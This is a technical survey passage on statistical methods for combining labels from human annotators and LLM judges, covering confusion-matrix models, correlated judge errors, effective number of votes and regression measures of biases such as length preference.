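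The model is identifiable if only one set of parameters fits the true frequencies of the votes, apart from the same set with the class labels swapped. With three evaluators and two classes, there are seven unknowns: the class prior, three sensitivities and three specificities. The frequencies of the eight vote patterns sum to 1, so seven of them are independent, which is just enough. With two evaluators, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies. Walter and Irwig likewise conclude that fewer than three observations per item require extra constraints.

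Suppose the researchers had votes only from A and B, who agree on 82% of the responses. Two evaluators who are each right 90% of the time would agree this often, but so would a perfect A and a B who is right 82% of the time. Walter and Irwig warn against treating one observer, such as a senior clinician, as free of error. If A and B are each right 90% of the time, treating A as perfect would understate B's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Adding a third evaluator solves the problem only if that evaluator does better or worse than chance, because random votes add no information.

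Researchers still apply the model to two evaluators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used it to merge the labels that two language models gave to about 35,000 code comments. With six types of task, the full model has 65 unknowns, but the 36 combinations of labels provide only 35 independent numbers, so the merged labels must depend partly on the starting values or on other assumptions. The researchers could have obtained the missing information by estimating the matrices from 500 comments that people had also coded by hand.

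### Models that allow other kinds of error

The Dawid-Skene model can express any pattern of confusion between classes, but it treats all items in a class as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), introduced a model called GLAD that drops this restriction for questions with two possible answers:

P(evaluator j labels item i correctly) = σ(a_j b_i)

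Here σ is the logistic function, a_j is the evaluator's ability, and b_i is a positive number that is larger for easier items. An evaluator with negative ability reverses the labels, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions.

In a simulation with 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper describes 50 simulated labellers with 25 good ones for every bad one, but the results make sense only if that ratio was reversed. Good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images, so a majority vote with 48 good labellers would almost never be wrong. GLAD's advantage probably applies to panels in which a few experts are heavily outnumbered.

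In GLAD, an evaluator with positive ability is right at least half the time, however hard the item is, so the model doesn't account for popular misconceptions. If most competent evaluators give the same wrong answer to an item, GLAD will tend to label that answer correct.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models careless annotators. On each item, an annotator gives the true label with probability t, and otherwise picks a label from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the item. This model, MACE, can represent a habit such as always clicking the first option, but not a specific confusion, such as ovarian cancer with lung cancer, or an evaluator who is reliably wrong. With two classes, sensitivity and specificity under MACE add up to 1 + t, so their sum is never below 1, but C's add up to 0.2. MACE could therefore only treat C as a spammer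 and discard the information in C's labels.

The simpler model often works well enough. When annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, MACE recovered 93% of the expert labels, as did two more complex models, while majority vote recovered 90%.

Raykar and colleagues use the content of the items only to infer the truth. They replace the class prior with a classifier that predicts each item's class from its features, and they fit it jointly with the annotators' error rates. They assume that each annotator's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all items, but acknowledge that this isn't entirely true, since some radiologists are especially good at detecting certain kinds of lesion. If length is among the features and most evaluators favour long responses, the classifier may also learn that long responses are correct, and the model's estimates of the truth will then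 include the bias.

Hierarchical Bayesian versions treat the evaluators as a sample from a population. They estimate what a typical evaluator is like and pull the estimates for evaluators with few labels towards it. Raykar and Yu instead pull the estimates for every annotator towards those of a spammer, then remove annotators whose labels don't give enough evidence that they aren't one. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) found that Dawid-Skene fails to reproduce some patterns in real ratings. The paper's Bayesian model gives each item a difficulty, a chance of guessing correctly, and a measure of how sharply it separates good raters from poor ones.

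Neural annotator layers can also estimate annotators' errors, without EM. In *Deep Learning from Crowds* (2018), a neural network estimates the true class, and a final "crowd layer" uses that estimate to predict each annotator's label. Training on the annotators' labels adjusts both parts at once, and removing the crowd layer afterwards leaves a classifier. This classifier performed about as well as EM-based methods, and in many cases much better. With one matrix per annotator, the crowd layer can represent the same errors as Dawid-Skene.

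### LLM judges and small evaluation sets

Researchers now use these models to combine the verdicts of LLM judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) combines human and LLM verdicts on pairs of responses. It gives each person a confusion matrix for the verdicts "first", "tie" and "second", and each LLM judge a number for its position bias. Each LLM judge sees every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changes the sign of the bias but not the difference in quality between the responses, so the model can separate the two.

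Confusion matrices need a lot of data when judges give scores instead of verdicts. On a five-point scale, each judge's matrix has 25 cells, so five judges have 125. If they each score 50 items, the 250 scores average two per cell. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, found that 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations with this setup.

AGORA needs only five numbers per judge on this scale. It gives each item i a quality q_i and models the scores as

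P(judge j gives item i a score of at least k) = σ(a_j q_i − t_jk)

The thresholds t_jk describe how harshly the judge uses the scale, and a_j describes how closely the judge's scores follow quality. A judge with a small a_j has little influence on the result.

Ahn compared methods of combining five LLM judges by how well the combined scores matched human ratings. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

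| Items scored | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | MACE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 summaries | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| 50 summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.546 | 0.550 |
| 360 dialogue responses | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| 50 dialogue responses | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| 50 translations | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.409 |

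Dawid-Skene matched AGORA on 1,600 summaries, but on 50 it was barely better than a plain average. With 30 randomly chosen panels of five judges and 50 items, Dawid-Skene's average correlation was lower than the plain average's on all three datasets. AGORA beat Dawid-Skene in 83% to 100% of these panels, depending on the dataset, but AGORA's correlation was less than 0.01 higher than the plain average's.

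AGORA's advantage grows when the judges vary in quality. When Ahn added up to eight judges who scored at random, the correlation on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436 for the plain average and from 0.533 to 0.469 for Dawid-Skene. AGORA's correlation stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

AGORA requires a_j to be positive, so it can ignore a judge that is reliably wrong but can't reverse that judge's scores to make use of them. It also infers quality from what the judges' scores have in common. If most judges reward length, the inferred quality will partly measure length, and a judge that doesn't reward length will look unreliable.

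### Errors that depend on the item's content

A confusion matrix describes errors only by class, so the probability that a person labels a truck as an automobile is the same for a clear photograph and a blurry one. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested whether real human errors depend only on the class. They paid crowd-workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Three people labelled each image. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, compared with 9.03% of majority labels.

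The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has official classes to check people's labels against. Wei and colleagues sorted the images in each true class into five clusters of similar pictures, using a neural network's internal representation. For each cluster, they calculated how often people chose each label. If errors depended only on the true class, the five clusters of deer, for example, would show the same rates apart from chance variation.

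The rates differed clearly between clusters. For comparison, Wei and colleagues generated artificial errors with the same overall confusion matrix, whose rates were nearly the same in every cluster. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the human errors depended only on class, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. This p-value overstates the certainty because the test combines ten repetitions on the same images, but the difference isn't in doubt.

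The difference also affects training. An image classifier trained on one set of individual human labels reached 85.0% accuracy, about 6 percentage points lower than one trained on artificial errors with the same confusion matrix. People tend to make mistakes on misleading images, so their wrong labels form patterns that a network can learn. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gap was only 1.2 points, and some training methods designed for noisy labels closed it.

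For evaluators of language models, ignoring content can produce false conclusions even when the error rate is low. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that labels with 95% accuracy can bias a later analysis by any amount if the errors are related to what that analysis measures.

Suppose two language models each answer 70% of questions correctly, one at length and the other briefly. A judge accepts every correct answer and rejects every short wrong one, but accepts a third of the long wrong ones. The judge grades 95% of the answers correctly, yet it accepts 80% of the verbose model's answers and 70% of the brief model's.

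Correcting these scores with a single confusion matrix makes the comparison worse. Across both models, the judge accepts one wrong answer in six. *Noisy but Valid* relates the measured rate to the true one as follows:

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Here the true positive rate (TPR) is 1 and the false positive rate (FPR) is 1/6. Solving for the true rates gives 76% for the verbose model and 64% for the brief one, so the false gap grows from 10 percentage points to 12. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a version of this correction that estimates separate rates for different groups of items. Grouping the answers by length would remove the gap, but researchers would first have to suspect that length affects the evaluator's errors.

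The choice of classes also determines which biases a confusion matrix can show. When evaluators compare two responses, the classes are usually "the first is better" and "the second is better". The matrix then shows a position bias, because an evaluator with that bias makes more errors in one class than in the other. It doesn't show a length bias if the longer response comes first as often as it comes second. The invented evaluator of decimals, whose errors depend on length and version-like numbers, would appear to be right 70% of the time in both classes.

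Researchers could change the classes to "the longer response is right" and "the shorter response is right". The same evaluator would then be right 80% of the time in one class and 60% in the other, which reveals the length bias. The habit with version-like numbers would still not show up, because such numbers are equally common in both classes.

Clustering the items, as Wei and colleagues did, could reveal this habit without anyone naming it in advance, as long as reference labels are available. A cluster of only version-like pairs would have an error rate of 60%, compared with 20% for the other pairs. Someone would still have to work out what the items in the cluster have in common.

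## Errors that evaluators share

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that evaluators err independently within each true class, so it treats their agreement as strong evidence. If they all make the same mistake, the model estimates that their answer is correct and that they are all accurate.

Suppose three evaluators compare pairs of decimals. On three quarters of the pairs, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On the other quarter, the numbers look like software versions, and each evaluator is wrong 90% of the time, again independently. Each evaluator's true accuracy is 70%, but the three agree just as often on version-like pairs as on the rest. If the right answer is equally likely to come first or second, their votes have the same distribution as those of three independent evaluators who are right 90% of the time. Dawid-Skene would estimate that each evaluator is 90% accurate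 and that 97.2% of its own labels are correct. Only 73.6% would be correct, and collecting more pairs wouldn't help, because the votes perfectly fit the assumption of three independent, 90% accurate evaluators.

Dependence can also cause errors in a model that uses every evaluator's correct error rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a constructed example with three annotators, in which the first and third tend to vote alike and the second tends to oppose them. On one item, the first votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". A model that assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%, but the correct figure is 3.8%. The model greatly overestimates how often the second and third annotators both vote "yes" when that is the true answer. Individually, they vote "yes" on 38% and 25%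 of such items, so independence would imply that both do so on about 10%, but the actual figure is 0.03%.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent evaluators that would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. Let each of k evaluators have an error indicator with variance v, and let φ be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The variance of the panel's average error is then

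(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For n independent evaluators, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. As the panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so adding correlated evaluators soon helps very little.

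In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference.

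On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

No number of judges with this correlation could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96.

To measure how much the correlation reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges vote independently. Each judge had a separate confusion matrix for easy, medium and hard items, where hard items were those on which people disagreed most. For each item, the simulation drew the nine judges' votes separately from these matrices and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.

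| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes of ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Simulated independent voting | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

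The panel's accuracy on the three datasets was 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points below the accuracy expected from independent votes. The Dawid-Skene method closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI and did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on the other two datasets. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires some of the right answers, raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on two datasets, but researchers also need right answers to identify that judge.

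Unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If they had voted independently, the expected number would be less than one. All nine chose the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher for two judges from the same family than for two from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.603. Rewording the prompt barely changed the results. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

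People's errors seem to be more independent than the AI judges', but the comparison favours people. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the 100 human labels, and the reference was the majority of those same 100. A mistake that most people make is therefore treated as the right answer and never counts as a human error. If all nine AI judges made the same mistake, their measured accuracy would rise. A fair comparison would need a reference that doesn't depend on either group's judgments, such as the correct answer to an arithmetic question.

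### Predicting a panel's accuracy from its correlation

Effective votes describe the variance of an average, which isn't quite the same as the accuracy of a majority. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, predicted the majority's accuracy directly. They asked one LLM judge the same question several times and took the majority of its answers. They modeled the judge's chance q of being right as varying across items, following a beta distribution with mean p and variance ρp(1 − p). The majority's predicted accuracy is the chance that most of the answers are right, averaged over q.

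The correlation ρ is the share of the variance in a judge's errors that recurs when it judges the same items again. On LLMBar, a set of adversarial comparisons, ρ ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 across sizes of the Qwen3 model, so repeated votes added almost nothing. The smallest model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Predictions of the majority's accuracy that assumed independent votes missed by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second dataset, PandaLM. Predictions that included the correlation missed by 0.8 and 0.4. This was an easy test, since Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes whose majority they predicted. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent voting would, but Yang and colleagues tested the corrected formula only on repeated votes from one judge.

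The formula also fits Kohli's nine different judges. Given their average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI and the correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine would be right on 28.8% of items, all nine wrong on 4.7%, and at least five right on 71%. All nine were actually right on 29.0% of items and wrong on 5.1%, and the majority vote was right on 72.0%. (With three possible labels, four correct votes can sometimes win, which would account for part of the last difference.) The average accuracy and average correlation are enough to reproduce the panel's poor performance, but they don't explain why the judges' errors are correlated.

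### How much does difficulty explain?

Some items are harder than others, so judges who never influence each other and share no bias will still tend to fail on the same ones. But Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI to shared difficulty, or 13.5% when sorting the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

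These results show that disagreement among people explains little of the correlation among judges. They don't show that the judges share a bias, because an item can be easy for people and hard for language models. A measure of difficulty based on the error rates of other language models would probably explain much more of the correlation. But if every item on which the judges fail together counted as "hard for language models", difficulty would explain all of the correlation, and researchers would still not know what makes those items hard.

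Wrong reference labels may also explain some of the correlation between judges' errors, because every judge that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong. Of the 51 MNLI items on which all nine judges were marked wrong, 22 had a reference label that fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen.

### Judges that share mistakes with the models they grade

Correlated errors also matter when a judge grades another model, because a judge that shares the model's false belief will mark its wrong answer as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap.

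Two accurate models agree often simply because both are often right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a multiple-choice question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own output probabilities. It is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o, averaged over all questions. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the right option. With m options per question,

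chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models are each 70% accurate on questions with four options, and each assigns probability 1 to the answer it chooses. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If both are right on 55% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 9%, observed agreement is 0.64 and CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each model is right or wrong, so it would count two different wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them as disagreement.

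Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the right answers. They used CAPA to measure how similar the models' mistakes were to each judge's, calculating it from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own. The correlation between score and similarity, controlling for the graded model's accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

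Keeping a judge from grading its own answers is therefore not enough to prevent favouritism. The study shows only a correlation, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how to make a model's mistakes less similar to a judge's without changing the model's abilities. A shared writing style could raise both similarity and scores. But shared false beliefs are the simplest explanation when a judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

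In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model as a judge, scoring other models' multiple-choice answers against its own so that writing style could not affect the scores. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because they received no credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

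Models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, whose questions usually have ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one.

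Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA among 130 models. Better judges may therefore fail to catch each other's mistakes.

### Newer judges and a stricter baseline

The models in these studies are no longer current, but a more recent comparison found the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three LLM judges with Jev, a typed decision model that writes no text and so might be expected to make different mistakes. All four graded essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria.

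The researchers took Jev's twelve most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales. Three LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The figure was 86.5% for the errors of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

The baseline for these figures is stricter than random choice. Judges that are all harsher than the human raters will often give the same grade that is too low, whatever the text says. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and correct grade. These counts predicted that 50.3% of the verdicts would repeat Jev's errors and 47.9% would repeat the Decider's. General harshness accounts for about half of the repeated errors, and the rest depend on something in the text itself.

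The study does not establish why the judges share these errors. Human raters had disagreed about the text in 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings, so many of these texts may have no clear grade. The judges may also have applied the criteria too literally, or lacked conventions that the raters knew. Combining the judges helped little. A scheme that used Jev's verdict when it was confident and an LLM judge's otherwise was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

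### Models that allow for dependence

Several methods try to model shared errors instead of assuming there are none. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores reflect both the true quality of a response and one or more hidden confounders, such as length, that affect several judges.

One version of the method, CARE-SVD, starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, Θ, and splits it into two parts:

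Θ = S − L

The few non-zero entries in the matrix S represent direct links between particular judges. The matrix L has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of it, and these patterns represent the hidden factors. The method treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as confounders, then weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the quality factor. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles categories such as "correct" and "incorrect", and needs three groups of judges whose scores are independent of one another once quality and the confounder are fixed.

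In a check on a set of rated answers, Zhao and colleagues added a simple program that scored answers by length. The method found a second factor tied mainly to this program and to one small language model, Gemma-3-1B, and barely to the human raters or most of the larger judges. This suggests a way to find which judges reward length, which is useful even to researchers who don't want to combine the judges' scores.

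CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest reported reduction in error was 26.8%, compared with a majority vote on a dataset called UltraFeedback. Compared with a plain average on the same data, the reduction was about 9%. On five of the six datasets with two possible answers, either CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor was the most accurate method, but which of them did better varied. On one set of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time and CARE-SVD only 54.3%, worse than a majority vote. Zhao and colleagues chose the methods' settings by testing them on a labelled 15% of the data. Someone without any reference labels would have to guess both the version and the settings.

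CARE-SVD's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest shared factor. If most judges respond more to length than to quality, it will label length as quality. In a simulation where a confounder dominated, its accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct groups of judges and some labelled examples to identify which factor was quality.

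Balasubramanian and colleagues model the links between judges directly, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

P(votes | class) ∝ exp(Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k)

J_j is 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise. h_j describes the judge's own tendency to vote "yes", and W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together. In the most general version, h_j and W_jk can both differ between the true classes. With six judges, replacing a weighted vote that assumes independence with this version raised accuracy from 82% to 90% on judging relevance, from 72% to 79% on toxicity and from 61% to 68% on summaries. It has 43 unknowns, versus 13 for Dawid-Skene, so it needs more data.

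These gains conflict with Kohli's view that no method of combining votes can do much with only two effective votes. Kohli's experiments covered weighted votes and Dawid-Skene, and n_eff measures only how much averaging reduces variance. The pattern of agreement among judges can contain information that averaging discards. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a case in which every judge votes "yes" half the time, whatever the truth. The judges mostly vote together, in either direction, when the right answer is "yes", and their votes split roughly evenly when it is "no". Counting "yes" votes, or using a method that assumes independence, gives no information about the answer however many judges there are, but checking how lopsided the vote is identifies it almost perfectly in a large panel.

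Real panels may rarely behave this way. The votes of the three evaluators of decimals show no sign of dependence, so finding their shared mistake requires information beyond the votes, such as reference labels.

### Checking a panel

Researchers who have reference labels can check a panel before relying on it. They can record every evaluator's errors on the same items, then calculate n_eff and the correlation between each pair of evaluators' errors. A few hundred items are enough for a rough estimate, since Kohli's settled after about 200 to 300.

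The next step is to remove the correlation that difficulty and documented biases explain. For each evaluator j and item i, let e_ij be 1 if the evaluator errs and 0 otherwise, and calculate

r_ij = e_ij − p_j(x_i)

Here x_i describes the item's difficulty and its listed features, such as whether the wrong response is longer. p_j(x_i) is the evaluator's error rate on other items with the same description. The correlation between two evaluators' values of r measures the shared error that the description does not explain. The measure of difficulty has to come from outside the panel, because classifying an item as hard when the panel got it wrong would remove the correlation the researchers want to measure.

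Suppose two evaluators both have the error rates of the hypothetical decimal evaluator described earlier, whose errors depend on length and version-like numbers. If nothing else connects them, their errors have a correlation of 0.19. Accounting for length lowers it to 0.15, and accounting for version-like numbers as well lowers it to zero. A researcher who had listed only length would know from the remaining 0.15 that the evaluators had something else in common, but not what it was.

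The best place to look for new information is in the items that every evaluator gets wrong. Researchers should first check the reference labels of these items. Where the labels are correct, it helps to compare how often the evaluators give the same wrong answer with how often they give it on other items of the same true class, as Rao and Callison-Burch did. Without reference labels, researchers can have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, which a panel's users would normally trust most.

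On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, the panel chose "contradiction" 26 times in place of another label, although that was the right label for only 16.5% of the whole dataset. A tendency to see contradictions may plausibly be a bias, but researchers would first need to find it on items whose labels people don't dispute. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

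## Measuring the documented biases

To separate residual errors from documented ones, researchers need to know how strongly each documented bias affects an evaluator. They can fit a regression to existing judgements and estimate how well a feature such as length predicts them. Or they can write counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, only in length, and see which version the evaluator prefers. Both methods can give wrong estimates, and studies disagree on whether LLM judges favor long answers more or less than people do.

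### Regression on existing judgements

When an evaluator chooses between responses A and B, the usual model is

logit P(A chosen) = a + qΔQ + b₁Δx₁ + b₂Δx₂ + …

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. Each Δx is A's value of a feature, such as word count, minus B's, and ΔQ is the difference in quality. The constant a captures any preference for the position that A occupies. Researchers measure the features of every response, take the differences, usually divide each by its standard deviation, and estimate the coefficients. A positive b₁ means that more of feature 1 makes a response more likely to win when everything else in the model is equal.

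The hard part is measuring quality. Longer responses are often better, so if researchers leave out ΔQ, length gets the credit for quality:

estimated b ≈ b + q × c

Here c is the amount by which quality rises with each unit of the feature. Suppose quality rises by 0.3 per hundred words, and an evaluator gives quality a weight of 1 and has a length bias of 0.2 per hundred words. The regression estimate of the length bias would be 0.5, although 0.3 of that is a justified preference for better answers. Omitting another bias has the same effect. If long responses also have more headings, a bias towards headings will look like a bias towards length, however much data there is.

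Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, fitted a model of this kind to 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, once for the choices of human experts and once for those of each of four LLM judges. The features were length, three properties of the citations, and the share of each answer's content that the other lacked. The model also accounted for part of the difference in quality with terms for the language models that wrote the answers.

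When experts judged, an answer one standard deviation longer was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI judges Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. The experts showed no clear preference for length on the same pairs, so the AI judges' preference probably isn't explained by the longer answers being better. Telling the AI judges in the prompt to avoid length bias left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged.

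Regression also works on the scores of reward models. An early example is Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, who wanted to know which features a reward model had absorbed from Anthropic-HH, the dataset of human preferences in which Yeh and colleagues found many wrong labels. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features. Two were goals of the training (helpfulness and harmlessness), and 17 were features that the reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence. The regression was

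score = α_i + Σ β_f x_f + ε

Each prompt i has its own constant α_i, so the regression compares responses to the same prompt. The coefficient β_f, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, is the number of points that feature f adds to the score. Training on Anthropic-HH raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, on a scale from about −8 to 6.

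These numbers depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels. If the model tends to label a response as eloquent because of some other quality that makes the response convincing, the imprint of eloquence includes the effect of that quality too.

Features that often occur together also make it hard to estimate each one's effect, because few responses have one feature without the other. A common check is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature with a factor above 5, or an R² above 0.8. This makes the remaining estimates more stable, but they then include the effects of the dropped features.

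### Comparing a judge with people

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, put people and judges into a single model, called Bridge:

judge score = β × human score + γ × features

The human score, Z_h, measures how much people like a response, or how much more they like one response than another. β describes how strongly the judge's score, Z_l, varies with Z_h. Each feature has its own γ, which is positive if the judge gives the feature more credit than people do and negative if it gives less.

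Nobody observes the two scores directly. People give labels on an ordered scale, such as "first response", "tie" and "second response", and the model assumes that

P(human label is below level k) = σ(α_k − Z_h)

where the cutoffs α_k divide up the scale. The same formula with different cutoffs connects the judge's score to its verdicts.

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the model in three steps. First, they found the probability that the judge gives each possible verdict. They read these probabilities directly from the output of the GPT models, and estimated them for the other judges by asking for each verdict 50 times. Second, they looked for the judge scores and cutoffs that best reproduced the probabilities. (With only two verdicts, the judge's score is the logit of its probability.) Third, they rearranged the equation as Z_h = (Z_l − γX)/β, where X stands for the features, and used ordinal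 logistic regression to predict the human labels from the judge's scores and the features. The coefficients of this regression determine β and γ.

They applied Bridge to six judges, from GPT-4.1 to small open models, on two benchmarks. In BigGen Bench, people rated 2,780 responses on a five-level scale. In Chatbot Arena, users chose between the answers of two anonymous models, and the study used 5,000 of these comparisons. The researchers started with 47 candidate features, including word count, sentiment and an LLM's rating of creativity. They merged closely correlated features and adjusted the significance tests for the number of features. The table gives the range of γ across the six judges for the clearest differences.

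| Feature | BigGen Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.83 to −0.39 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | no clear difference | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.31 to −0.12 | no clear difference |
| Bold text | no clear difference | 0.25 to 0.77 |

The judges gave more credit to bold text and less to creativity than Chatbot Arena's users did. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that many of these users were playing with the models, while nobody had told the judges to value creativity.

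A feature missing from the table may still matter. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a random half of the data, they found only 60% of the effects they had found in the full BigGen Bench data and 46% of those in Chatbot Arena.

Bridge also predicts human labels better than the judges' raw verdicts do, but a version without any features achieved most of the improvement. That version sets γ to zero, so it only adjusts how the judge uses the scale, for instance by correcting overconfident verdicts. Adding the features somewhat improved the predicted probabilities on both benchmarks, but raised accuracy noticeably only on Chatbot Arena. The 47 features therefore explain only a small part of the difference between judges and people. The rest could be noise, biases that nobody listed, or knowledge that only one side has.

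### Why Bridge finds a preference for short answers

According to Bridge, all six judges reward length less than people do, and so does GPT-4 Turbo. The usual account is that LLM judges are biased towards long answers.

Part of the conflict comes from measuring bias against different references. Suppose two responses are equally good, and people choose the longer one 70% of the time while a judge chooses it 60% of the time. The judge is biased towards length by 10 percentage points compared with an even split, but towards brevity by 10 points compared with people. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that corrections should be relative to people if the aim is to match human preferences. Removing this judge's preference for length entirely would widen its gap with people from 10 points to 20.

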